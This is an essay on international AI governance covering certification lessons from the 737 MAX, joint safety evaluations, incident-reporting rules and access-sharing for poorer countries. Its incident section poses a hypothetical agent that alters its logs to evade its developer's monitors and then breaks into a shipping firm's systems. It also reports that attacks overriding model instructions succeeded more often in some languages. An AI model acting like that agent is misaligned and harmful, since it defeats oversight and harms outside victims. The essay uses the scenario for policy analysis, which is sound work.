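The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and European regulators followed the same month. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. A MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. The first two faults in MCAS that the FAA (2021) listed in its own review were that the software relied on a single sensor and that it could keep repeating its command.

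Foreign regulators had relied on the FAA, which had relied on Boeing. Regulators commonly let a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on their behalf, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to this practice. But it found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. Some FAA engineers had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft, and there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the regulator. Boeing had changed MCAS from a fairly mild system to a much more aggressive one during development, but the certification documents were not kept up to date. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully understand the system either.

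The rules also allowed Boeing to certify the MAX as a new version of an aircraft that dated from 1967, so it had to reassess only the parts it had changed and the areas those changes affected. Boeing followed this procedure, but the procedure did not adequately cover how the changes worked together. AI regulators could easily make the same mistake, because developers update their models often and can present each version as a small change.

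### How trust failed and what regulators changed

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union followed on 12 March, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not ground it until 13 March. Other regulators had usually followed the FAA's lead on American aircraft. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* described the findings of the international review as a blow to the agency's long-established primacy.

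Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and acted only once each time they detected a problem. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020. European regulators cleared it in January 2021 after their own review, with some extra conditions, and China waited until December 2021. In December 2020 the US Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for pressuring them. European regulators also began examining American designs more closely.

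None of these regulators gave up recognition. A calculation with invented numbers shows why partial checking makes sense. Suppose each regulator misses 10% of serious faults. If two regulators each check the whole aircraft independently, both miss 1%. If the second accepts the first's approval without checking, 10% get through. Now suppose 80% of the faults are in the new parts of the design, and the second regulator checks only those. The share that gets through is

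10% × (20% + 80% × 10%) = 2.8%

The second regulator gets most of the benefit of a full check with much less work. It loses that benefit if it reads only the documents that misled the first regulator, because the two checks are then no longer independent.

The review was also an unusual example of rivals cooperating. Its 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other authorities, including China's, even though the United States and China were in a trade war. They could make recommendations without reaching a consensus, so no member could block another's criticism.

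### Standards and crosswalks for AI

The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two global standards bodies published in 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, keep records and correct problems. An independent auditor can certify that the organisation does so. American and Chinese experts sit on the committee responsible for it, and China has adopted it as a national standard. A certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, but not that a particular model is safe. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the EU's AI Act, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company define risk in terms of its own objectives.

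In October 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Singapore's media and technology regulator published a crosswalk, which matches parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to parts of AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. NIST's framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), while AI Verify has 11 principles, such as transparency and human oversight. If a company using AI Verify has recorded who can override its AI system, it can use the crosswalk to find where that record belongs in NIST's framework.

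This saves paperwork, but both frameworks are voluntary, and neither government has to accept results from the other's framework. Requirements with the same wording can also differ in strictness. A useful crosswalk would therefore mark each pair as equivalent, partly equivalent or different, and list any missing evidence.

### What joint testing has found

Countries can recognise one another's AI tests only if different laboratories would get the same result. Government AI institutes have studied this since November 2024 through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

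*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test of two open-weight models in ten languages. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and the gap was widest for attacks that try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. In Japan's analysis, such attacks on one model succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. Privacy results were worse in English, however, so a country cannot assume that an English test gives the most favourable result.

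The results also depended on the method of grading. The institutes used another language model as an automated judge and compared its verdicts with those of human annotators. The two disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, the highest rate for any language. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, people found 81 unacceptable and the automated judge found only 41, so the same model scored 80% with human graders and 90% with the automated one. If a country had set a pass mark of 85%, the model would have failed with the human graders and passed with the automated judge.

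French and English annotators also sometimes disagreed about answers with similar content. Local law can make a test question useless. One prompt tested whether a model would help a user infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

Agents are even harder to test consistently. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of private information. One agent behaved safely in an average of 46% of tasks, and the other in 23%. One automated judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and a second disagreed on 23–41%.

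An AI agent may appear safe only because it lacks the skill to do harm. One agent resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canadian analysts suspected that it was just less able to carry them out in Farsi. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A regulator that accepted such a result as evidence of safety would be relying on a weakness that the next version might not have.

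In a separate set of cybersecurity tests, raising a setting that controls randomness cut one model's average score by about 39%. Faults in the test environment may have affected 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) addresses some of these problems. It advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, but lets them vary the prompts when testing the most a model can do. It also recommends checking automated grading against human judgement. It does not cover agents, tests of safeguards or the interpretation of results, all of which a regulator would need before accepting another country's conclusions. The network's members plan to work on agents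 next. Until then, institutes could exchange their prompts, settings and full records of what each model did, so that each country can draw its own conclusions.

### Four sets of incident-reporting duties

Reporting rules are easier to connect than safety tests, because the authorities mostly need the same facts. Rules in New York, California, the European Union and China still differ on who must report, what they must report and when.

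| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Severe harm, or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | 72 hours from a determination or from facts that support a reasonable belief |
| California, since January 2026 | The same | Nearly the same | 15 days from discovery |
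| European Union | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the EU market | Serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| China | Operators of networks in China | Cybersecurity incidents above set levels, such as a leak of data on a million people | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |

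The two American laws share much of their text, and New York revised its law to bring it closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Both require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU figures come from a voluntary code that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The Act requires reports "without undue delay". China's deadlines come from general cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025, so they apply whether or not AI was involved.

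### One incident under all four

Suppose a Californian company develops a frontier model and sells it in New York and Europe but not in China. The company also uses an agent built on the model internally. The agent alters its activity logs to hide from the company's monitors, then breaks into the computer systems of a shipping firm with offices in Rotterdam and Shanghai. It copies records on two million Chinese customers and disrupts bookings in Europe for a day. Nobody is hurt. The company discovers all this at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2027, and the shipping firm's Shanghai office notices the intrusion at noon (both times are in the same time zone).

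| Rules | Who has to report | Deadline | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The Shanghai office | 4 p.m. on 1 March | It may not know that an AI agent was responsible |
| New York | The developer | 9 a.m. on 4 March | Whether the incident qualifies at all |
| European Union | The developer | 6 March, under the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches | Whether the breach was serious |
| California | The developer | 16 March | Whether the incident qualifies at all |

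The doubt about the American laws comes from their definitions. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone. The company would have to report this case only if the agent's deception showed that such a catastrophe had become materially more likely. Its lawyers could argue that a day of lost bookings does not show this. If they were right, neither state would require a report.

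The definitions matter more here than the gap between New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day one, which gets most of the attention. Even if California adopted New York's deadline, this incident could still go unreported in both states. The Chinese authorities would hear first, from a victim that may think an ordinary hacker was responsible, while the developer that knows the cause has no duty to tell those authorities.

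### A common minimum report

Regulators could solve part of this problem by sharing a form, without changing their laws. New York and California already ask for the same four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out New York's list, and CounselStack reproduces California's. The form could have a core page for every authority and a separate annex for each law.

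| Core page | Annexes |
|---|---|
| Reference number, so authorities can match reports of the same event | New York and California: why the incident meets the legal definition |
| When the incident began and who discovered it when | European Union: the model's role, the harm, and later updates on causes and repairs |
| The developer and model, or "AI involvement suspected" if a victim is reporting | China: severity level, losses and steps taken |
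| What happened, in plain words, and whether it involved internal use | |
| Countries and types of system affected | |
| Whether the agent is still running, and a contact who can answer day and night | |

When its first deadline arrived, a developer would send the core page to every participating authority whose territory the incident affected. Each authority would keep its own definitions, deadlines and penalties. Like a first alert between governments, the core page would not be an admission. A developer could file it without conceding that the incident meets any legal definition. Both American laws already let developers amend a report later.

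In the example, the developer would file the core page by 4 March if it accepted that New York's law applied, and otherwise by 6 March under the European code. Either way, California would get the page at least ten days before its own deadline. The Shanghai office would tick "AI involvement suspected" if it had evidence of an agent. Chinese law restricts what a company can send to foreign authorities, so Chinese officials would have to decide whether to pass on the office's page, perhaps through the incident channel between the two governments.

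The core page has to leave out weights, security details and customers' data so that officials can share it. New York's law lets its office send reports to "other governmental entities", while California's law names the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. A Californian official might therefore lack clear authority to forward a report to Brussels, so the developer should file it there directly.

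The American laws also provide limited recognition of other rules. Each state may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, though New York also requires the developer to send it a copy of the federal report. Neither law extends this recognition to foreign rules. If both did, the EU's five-day limit for reporting cybersecurity breaches could meet California's timing requirement but not New York's 72-hour limit.

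A voluntary form won't help much if companies prefer not to report incidents. Governments could make the form more attractive by accepting its core page as the first part of the legal report. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the summary contains very few cases in a year when several AI agents broke into outside systems, the definitions are probably too narrow.

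### How these arrangements fail

Recognition gives companies a reason to seek approval wherever it is easiest. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant based on a recalled design and found a Slovak certifier willing to approve it for sale across the EU. Signs of this problem include a small office that approves far more products than its staff could examine and a company that withdraws an application in one country and soon succeeds in another. Regulators can respond by sharing the names of applicants they have refused and retesting a random sample of approved products.

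Recognition without inspection is harder to notice because it looks like efficiency. A regulator that has not questioned a foreign approval for years may have an excellent partner, or it may have stopped checking. It can find out by sending its own engineers to join some of the partner's examinations and by asking who did the original work. Before the 737 MAX crashes, asking this about the FAA's approval would have shown that Boeing had done much of the work itself. An agreement also needs a clause that lets either side quickly suspend recognition of one product without ending the whole arrangement, as China and the EU did with the MAX in March 2019.

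A few firms can come to control a standard because only they can afford to send people to every meeting. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) makes this point about industry bodies for AI, and notes that 118 countries belong to none of seven major international AI initiatives. These firms may know the technology best, so their presence doesn't prove bias. A standard is more suspicious if it requires a method that only its drafters sell, or if small companies with safe products fail it for lack of paperwork. Public money for independent experts, including some from poorer countries, would help.

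Governments can also use a safety rule to protect their own industry. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use a Chinese encryption standard, which foreign companies could obtain only through a small group of Chinese firms. It suspended the plan the next year after American objections. A rule probably serves trade more than safety if foreign applicants wait much longer than local ones, or if the regulator rejects equivalent evidence without giving a technical reason. National interests also affect AI testing. In its account of the network's work, NIST (2026) promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement. A government can do both, but its partners will accept its tests more readily if they can repeat them.

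## Sharing access with countries that lack the technology

Shared standards and test results are of little use to a country that has no advanced AI and no staff who could test it. Such a country also has little reason to adopt safety rules written by others, since it would take on duties and get nothing in return. Its cooperation still matters, because a developer that dislikes the rules at home could build a data centre there. Governments faced the same problem with nuclear reactors and with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and in both cases they offered technology or money in exchange for safeguards.

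### The size of the access divide

According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), countries other than the United States and China together had 10% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025. The United States had about 140 times as much of this computing power per person as those countries. The gap in control is probably wider, since American companies own many of the large data centres abroad. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

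Investment is concentrated too. Stanford University's AI Index put 2024 private investment in AI at $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. Public spending is too small to do much to offset this. UNCTAD reports that companies spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, compared with $1.5 billion from American agencies outside the Defense Department and $1.1 billion from the European Commission.

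People in poorer countries use AI less, and the gap is growing. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) estimates that 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North and 15.4% in the Global South used AI in early 2026. This gap had grown by 1.5 percentage points since the second half of 2025, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026), which attributes it to unequal internet access, digital skills and electricity. Malawi and Laos use less AI than their income and internet access would predict, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, probably because models handle their main languages badly.

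A country can use AI widely without building the leading models. In the United Arab Emirates, 70.1% of working-age people use it, compared with 31.3% in the United States. Influence requires skilled officials as well as users, but fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. The second Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares 135 countries, found that governments are making commitments faster than they build institutions to enforce them, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

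*Governing AI for Humanity*, a September 2024 report by a United Nations advisory body, counted 118 countries that took part in none of seven major AI initiatives. Most of the 118 are in the Global South, and only seven countries took part in every initiative. The count leaves out the UN's own work on AI, including UNESCO's recommendation and two General Assembly resolutions, so the 118 countries had somewhat more say than it suggests.

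Nobody seems to have repeated the count, and the UN panel still used the figure of 118 in July 2026. Attendance at least has improved, with delegations from 163 countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that month, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. But countries that attended could do little more than state their views, because the Dialogue produced a summary by its two chairs and no rules.

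### Reactors in exchange for promises

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that countries did not use it for military purposes.

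In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave Canada no right to send inspectors. India then built a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, using a method the United States had published. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from the reactor. The Indian government called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and denied breaking its promise. Canada had warned in 1971 that it would regard any explosion as a breach. It ended its nuclear aid, but India kept the reactor running until 2010.

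By then many countries had accepted a more formal bargain, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirmed their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promised the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. India never joined, objecting that the treaty let five countries keep their weapons. After India's test, the main suppliers agreed to restrict exports of the most sensitive equipment, and some developing countries saw this as a breach of Article IV.

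Researchers disagree about whether sharing nuclear technology made countries more likely to build bombs. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to acquire weapons. He suggested that these programmes draw scrutiny from other governments and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

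Canada's threat to end its aid was weak because India already had what it needed. A supplier of fuel can stop deliveries, but one that has handed over a reactor or published a method has little left to withhold. A deal that trades access for safeguards is therefore easier to enforce if inspections start before the recipient gets any access and the supplier then grants access in instalments.

### The Montreal Protocol

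The ozone layer shields the Earth from harmful ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The protocol has differentiated obligations, which vary in size or timing with a country's means. A developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year could delay its cuts by ten years. Governments later tightened the limits, requiring rich countries to give up nearly all CFCs by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

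China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first, partly because they did not want to pay Western companies for replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member now belongs to the protocol. The Fund pays the extra cost of complying. For example, if new equipment costs a refrigerator factory $1 million but saves it $200,000 in running costs, the Fund can pay $800,000. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the Fund's governing committee. The Fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million.

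Several conditions made the delay and the payments work, and AI lacks most of them.

| Condition | Ozone | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A safe replacement | Companies could sell other chemicals for the same job | A model that finds flaws in software helps attackers as well as defenders |
| Little harm from a late start | Developing countries used few CFCs, and the delay had an end date | Ten years covers many generations of models, and a developer could move to an exempt country |
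| Agreement about the harm | Ultraviolet light threatened people everywhere | Governments disagree about how serious the dangers are |
| Independent measurement | Air samples can reveal illegal production | Inspectors would need access to private data centres |
| Pressure on outsiders | Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out | A few companies control key steps in making chips, but the United States and China do not act together |

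Measurement remained important after CFCs were banned. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had risen, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. No comparable measurement would reveal a secret AI training run. Chatham House also argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

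A few companies dominate the supply of equipment for AI, so countries that want it would have a reason to accept safeguards in return for access. The United Nations panel reports that a single company has at least 80% of the world market in each of three areas: advanced chip-making machines, the most advanced chip production and the design of AI chips. But these companies are all in the United States or its partner countries, so China would see a trade restriction as a weapon against it unless it helped write the rules.

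A delay could still work for duties that need money and trained staff. A country might have five years to set up a testing office, with a fund paying for it, but have to report dangerous incidents and declare very large training runs from the first day. The delay should depend on what developers do in the country, not only on its income. It would then end as soon as a developer planned a frontier training run there, so developers would gain nothing by moving there to escape the rules.

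### Five ways to share AI

A supplier that can withdraw access can stop misuse, but this power also makes the recipient dependent on the supplier. Every form of sharing involves this trade-off to some degree.

| Form of access | Benefit | Risk of misuse | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished services | They work at once, without local chips or specialists | Lower: the supplier can watch for misuse and block users, though some get through | High: the supplier sets prices and rules and can end the service |
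| Computing time | Local researchers can train and adapt their own models | Moderate: the owner can check users and limit the size of jobs | High during the work, but the finished model can stay |
| Open weights | Users can adapt a model and keep sensitive data at home | High: anyone can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model | Low for the present model, higher for updates and chips |
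| Training of people | Graduates can build, test and regulate AI from any supplier | Low, though some skills also help attackers | Low, unless the course teaches only one company's products |
| Money | The recipient can buy what it lacks | Depends on what it buys | Low if it can choose the supplier, high if the donor insists on its own companies |

Computing time is safer to share than it may seem, because useful local work needs little of it. Suppose researchers adapt a model with 7 billion parameters to a new language by training it on 10 billion tokens (fragments of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

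6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^10 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

A typical AI chip that does 10^15 operations a second and is busy 40% of the time would take about 12 days to teach a small model a language. A shared centre with 1,000 such chips could do roughly 80 of these jobs a day, but it would need about 80 years for a training run of 10^27 operations. The centre would still have to check its users, because removing a small model's safeguards takes even less computing power than teaching it a language.

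UNCTAD proposes a shared facility of this kind, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, along with a hub for training and technical help. In *Minding the AI Power Gap* (2023), Gruver-Barr and LaForge suggest copying Gavi, an alliance of governments, companies and foundations that has immunised nearly 900 million children. They also oppose licences for AI models, arguing that AI is software and not a weapon of mass destruction, and warning that licences would favour large companies. The warning still holds, though the comparison with weapons is harder to dismiss now that models can break into well-protected networks.

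However a technology is shared, the recipient needs local services to make use of it. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The United Nations panel credits the results partly to an existing care network that could treat the patients. The same software would prevent little blindness in a district without an eye clinic.

### Chinese open-weight models

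Chinese developers have made open weights an important way to get access to AI, even for rich users. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

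A hospital or ministry in a poorer country has even stronger reasons than Airbnb to choose a cheap model it can run itself. It also has fewer engineers, so it would find the model harder to replace. Open weights therefore make users less dependent on a supplier's permission, but switching models still takes work.

Attackers also use cheap models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September 2026 in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Since they used both, a ban on open releases would have removed only part of the threat. The agency also said the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

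Poorer countries often lack that security, and the United Nations panel considers them disproportionately vulnerable to misuse. Safeguards tend to be weaker in languages other than English, and a fraudster in East Africa might use a local language and a mobile payment system that the model's developer never tested. Anyone who shares open models with such countries should therefore also pay for security and local-language testing.

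Developers can reduce the danger further by testing each model before releasing its weights, and withholding them only if they would give attackers a large new ability. Poorer countries would then get the most capable models later, or only as a service, but they would keep the smaller models needed for most local uses.

### What Washington offers

The American SI Exports Program promotes complete packages of American technology. The U.S. Department of Commerce says the program's purposes include ensuring that global AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values". Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

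In November the department chose the first 33 packages. Each had to cover hardware, data, models, security and applications (Stan 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments, and the sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for individual deals that leave out some of these components.

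The programme could give buyers working systems quickly, but because it is a sales programme, it favours countries that can pay. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the government to use it as a tool of foreign policy, not just to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes a separate agreement in November that allows exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar, one of the world's richest countries, but that agreement does nothing for a poor country like Malawi.

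Washington also restricted access the week it announced the packages, by extending its chip licence requirements to Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts American-owned companies there if they meet reporting requirements. An Indonesian company that wants its own data centre may therefore have to wait for a licence when an American competitor in Jakarta does not. The bureau cites the risk that buyers will divert chips, but the exemption also makes it easier for local companies to rent computing power from American ones than to own it.

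### What Beijing and the United Nations offer

Xi's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization became China's main new offer on 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed its founding agreement. They include Russia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) notes that no country had formally announced it would join before the signing.

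People's Daily Online's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists the organisation's broad aims, which are international cooperation, global governance and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair", but gives no budget or amount of computing power. The next day, Xi Jinping promised that China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the G77, a group of developing countries, each would get seven or eight places a year. That would train enough people to staff a small testing office, but not a national industry.

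The United Nations has the widest membership but the fewest resources. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping countries build AI capacity. The United States and China each backed the other's resolution, which suggests that they can agree on access in principle. Neither resolution is binding or provides money.

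The Assembly later set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The panel gives every government the same evidence, which is most useful to those without their own experts. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, and the Dialogue will meet again in New York that May. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a rare opportunity while other channels for cooperation are shrinking. At the first session, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries, according to Brookings. He has also proposed a Global Fund on AI, which could do some of what the Multilateral Fund does if governments or companies paid into it.

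### What recipients want

Governments at the Global Dialogue asked for more than access to other people's systems. The chairs' summary, in the United Nations' *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, says countries need "capacity, not access alone" and lists computing power, data, skills and institutions among the gaps. Fudan University in China similarly argues that inclusive governance ultimately depends on giving countries capabilities, and that a place in the discussions is not enough.

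Many recipients also want to avoid choosing a bloc. According to Just Security's *Export controls*, India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because American export policy has become less predictable. Indonesia and Brazil helped found the Chinese organisation and can still buy American chips under licence. India used a similar strategy in the 1950s, when it built three large steelworks with Soviet, West German and British help.

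Staying out of both blocs is technically possible in AI. A country can run a Chinese open-weight model on American chips, keep the data in its own data centre and hire local engineers to adapt the model. If one supplier leaves, the country loses only part of the system. The new American option of single deals, rather than a package that covers every layer, makes mixing suppliers easier.

The strategy requires engineers to make parts from different suppliers work together, and each supplier may suspect that its rival will learn its secrets. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. India's market is large enough for it to resist such pressure, but a small country's may not be. Small countries can bargain better together, and the UN panel suggests that coalitions may have to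 pool their data, money, computing power, energy and skilled people. Fudan University expects looser cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing power and local-language data, to be more realistic than a single bloc of developing countries.

### Telling access from a promise

Rich countries promised in 2009 to provide $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries by 2020, but did not reach that sum until 2022. They could argue for years about what counted because the promise did not say which loans and private investments to include. An offer to share AI should therefore specify an amount, a date, who will pay and who will report how much has been delivered.

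A recipient country should also ask what it would keep if the supplier left, and whether it is free to buy from the supplier's rivals. Current offers differ widely on these points.

| Offer | Amount and date | What stays if the supplier leaves | Freedom to use rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export packages | Each contract sets them | The hardware the buyer owns, but perhaps not the models or updates | Lower if the buyer takes every layer from one group |
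| Chinese training places | 5,000 over five years | The graduates' skills | High, unless the courses cover only Chinese products |
| Chinese open-weight models | Available now | The downloaded model | High |
| Global Fund on AI | Still a proposal | Depends on what the money buys | Potentially high |

Contracts can protect a recipient that has to depend on a supplier. Fudan University recommends clauses against lock-in, which make it easier to change suppliers. Such a clause could give the recipient a year's notice before a service ends, a usable copy of its data, and the right to run the last version of the model on other machines.

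The buyer can test these rights before it needs them. A health ministry could disconnect the supplier for a day and see whether its own staff can keep the screening software running, correct a fault and move the patients' records to a backup system. If they can't, the ministry may still decide the service is worth buying, but it should keep using its older screening method until they can.
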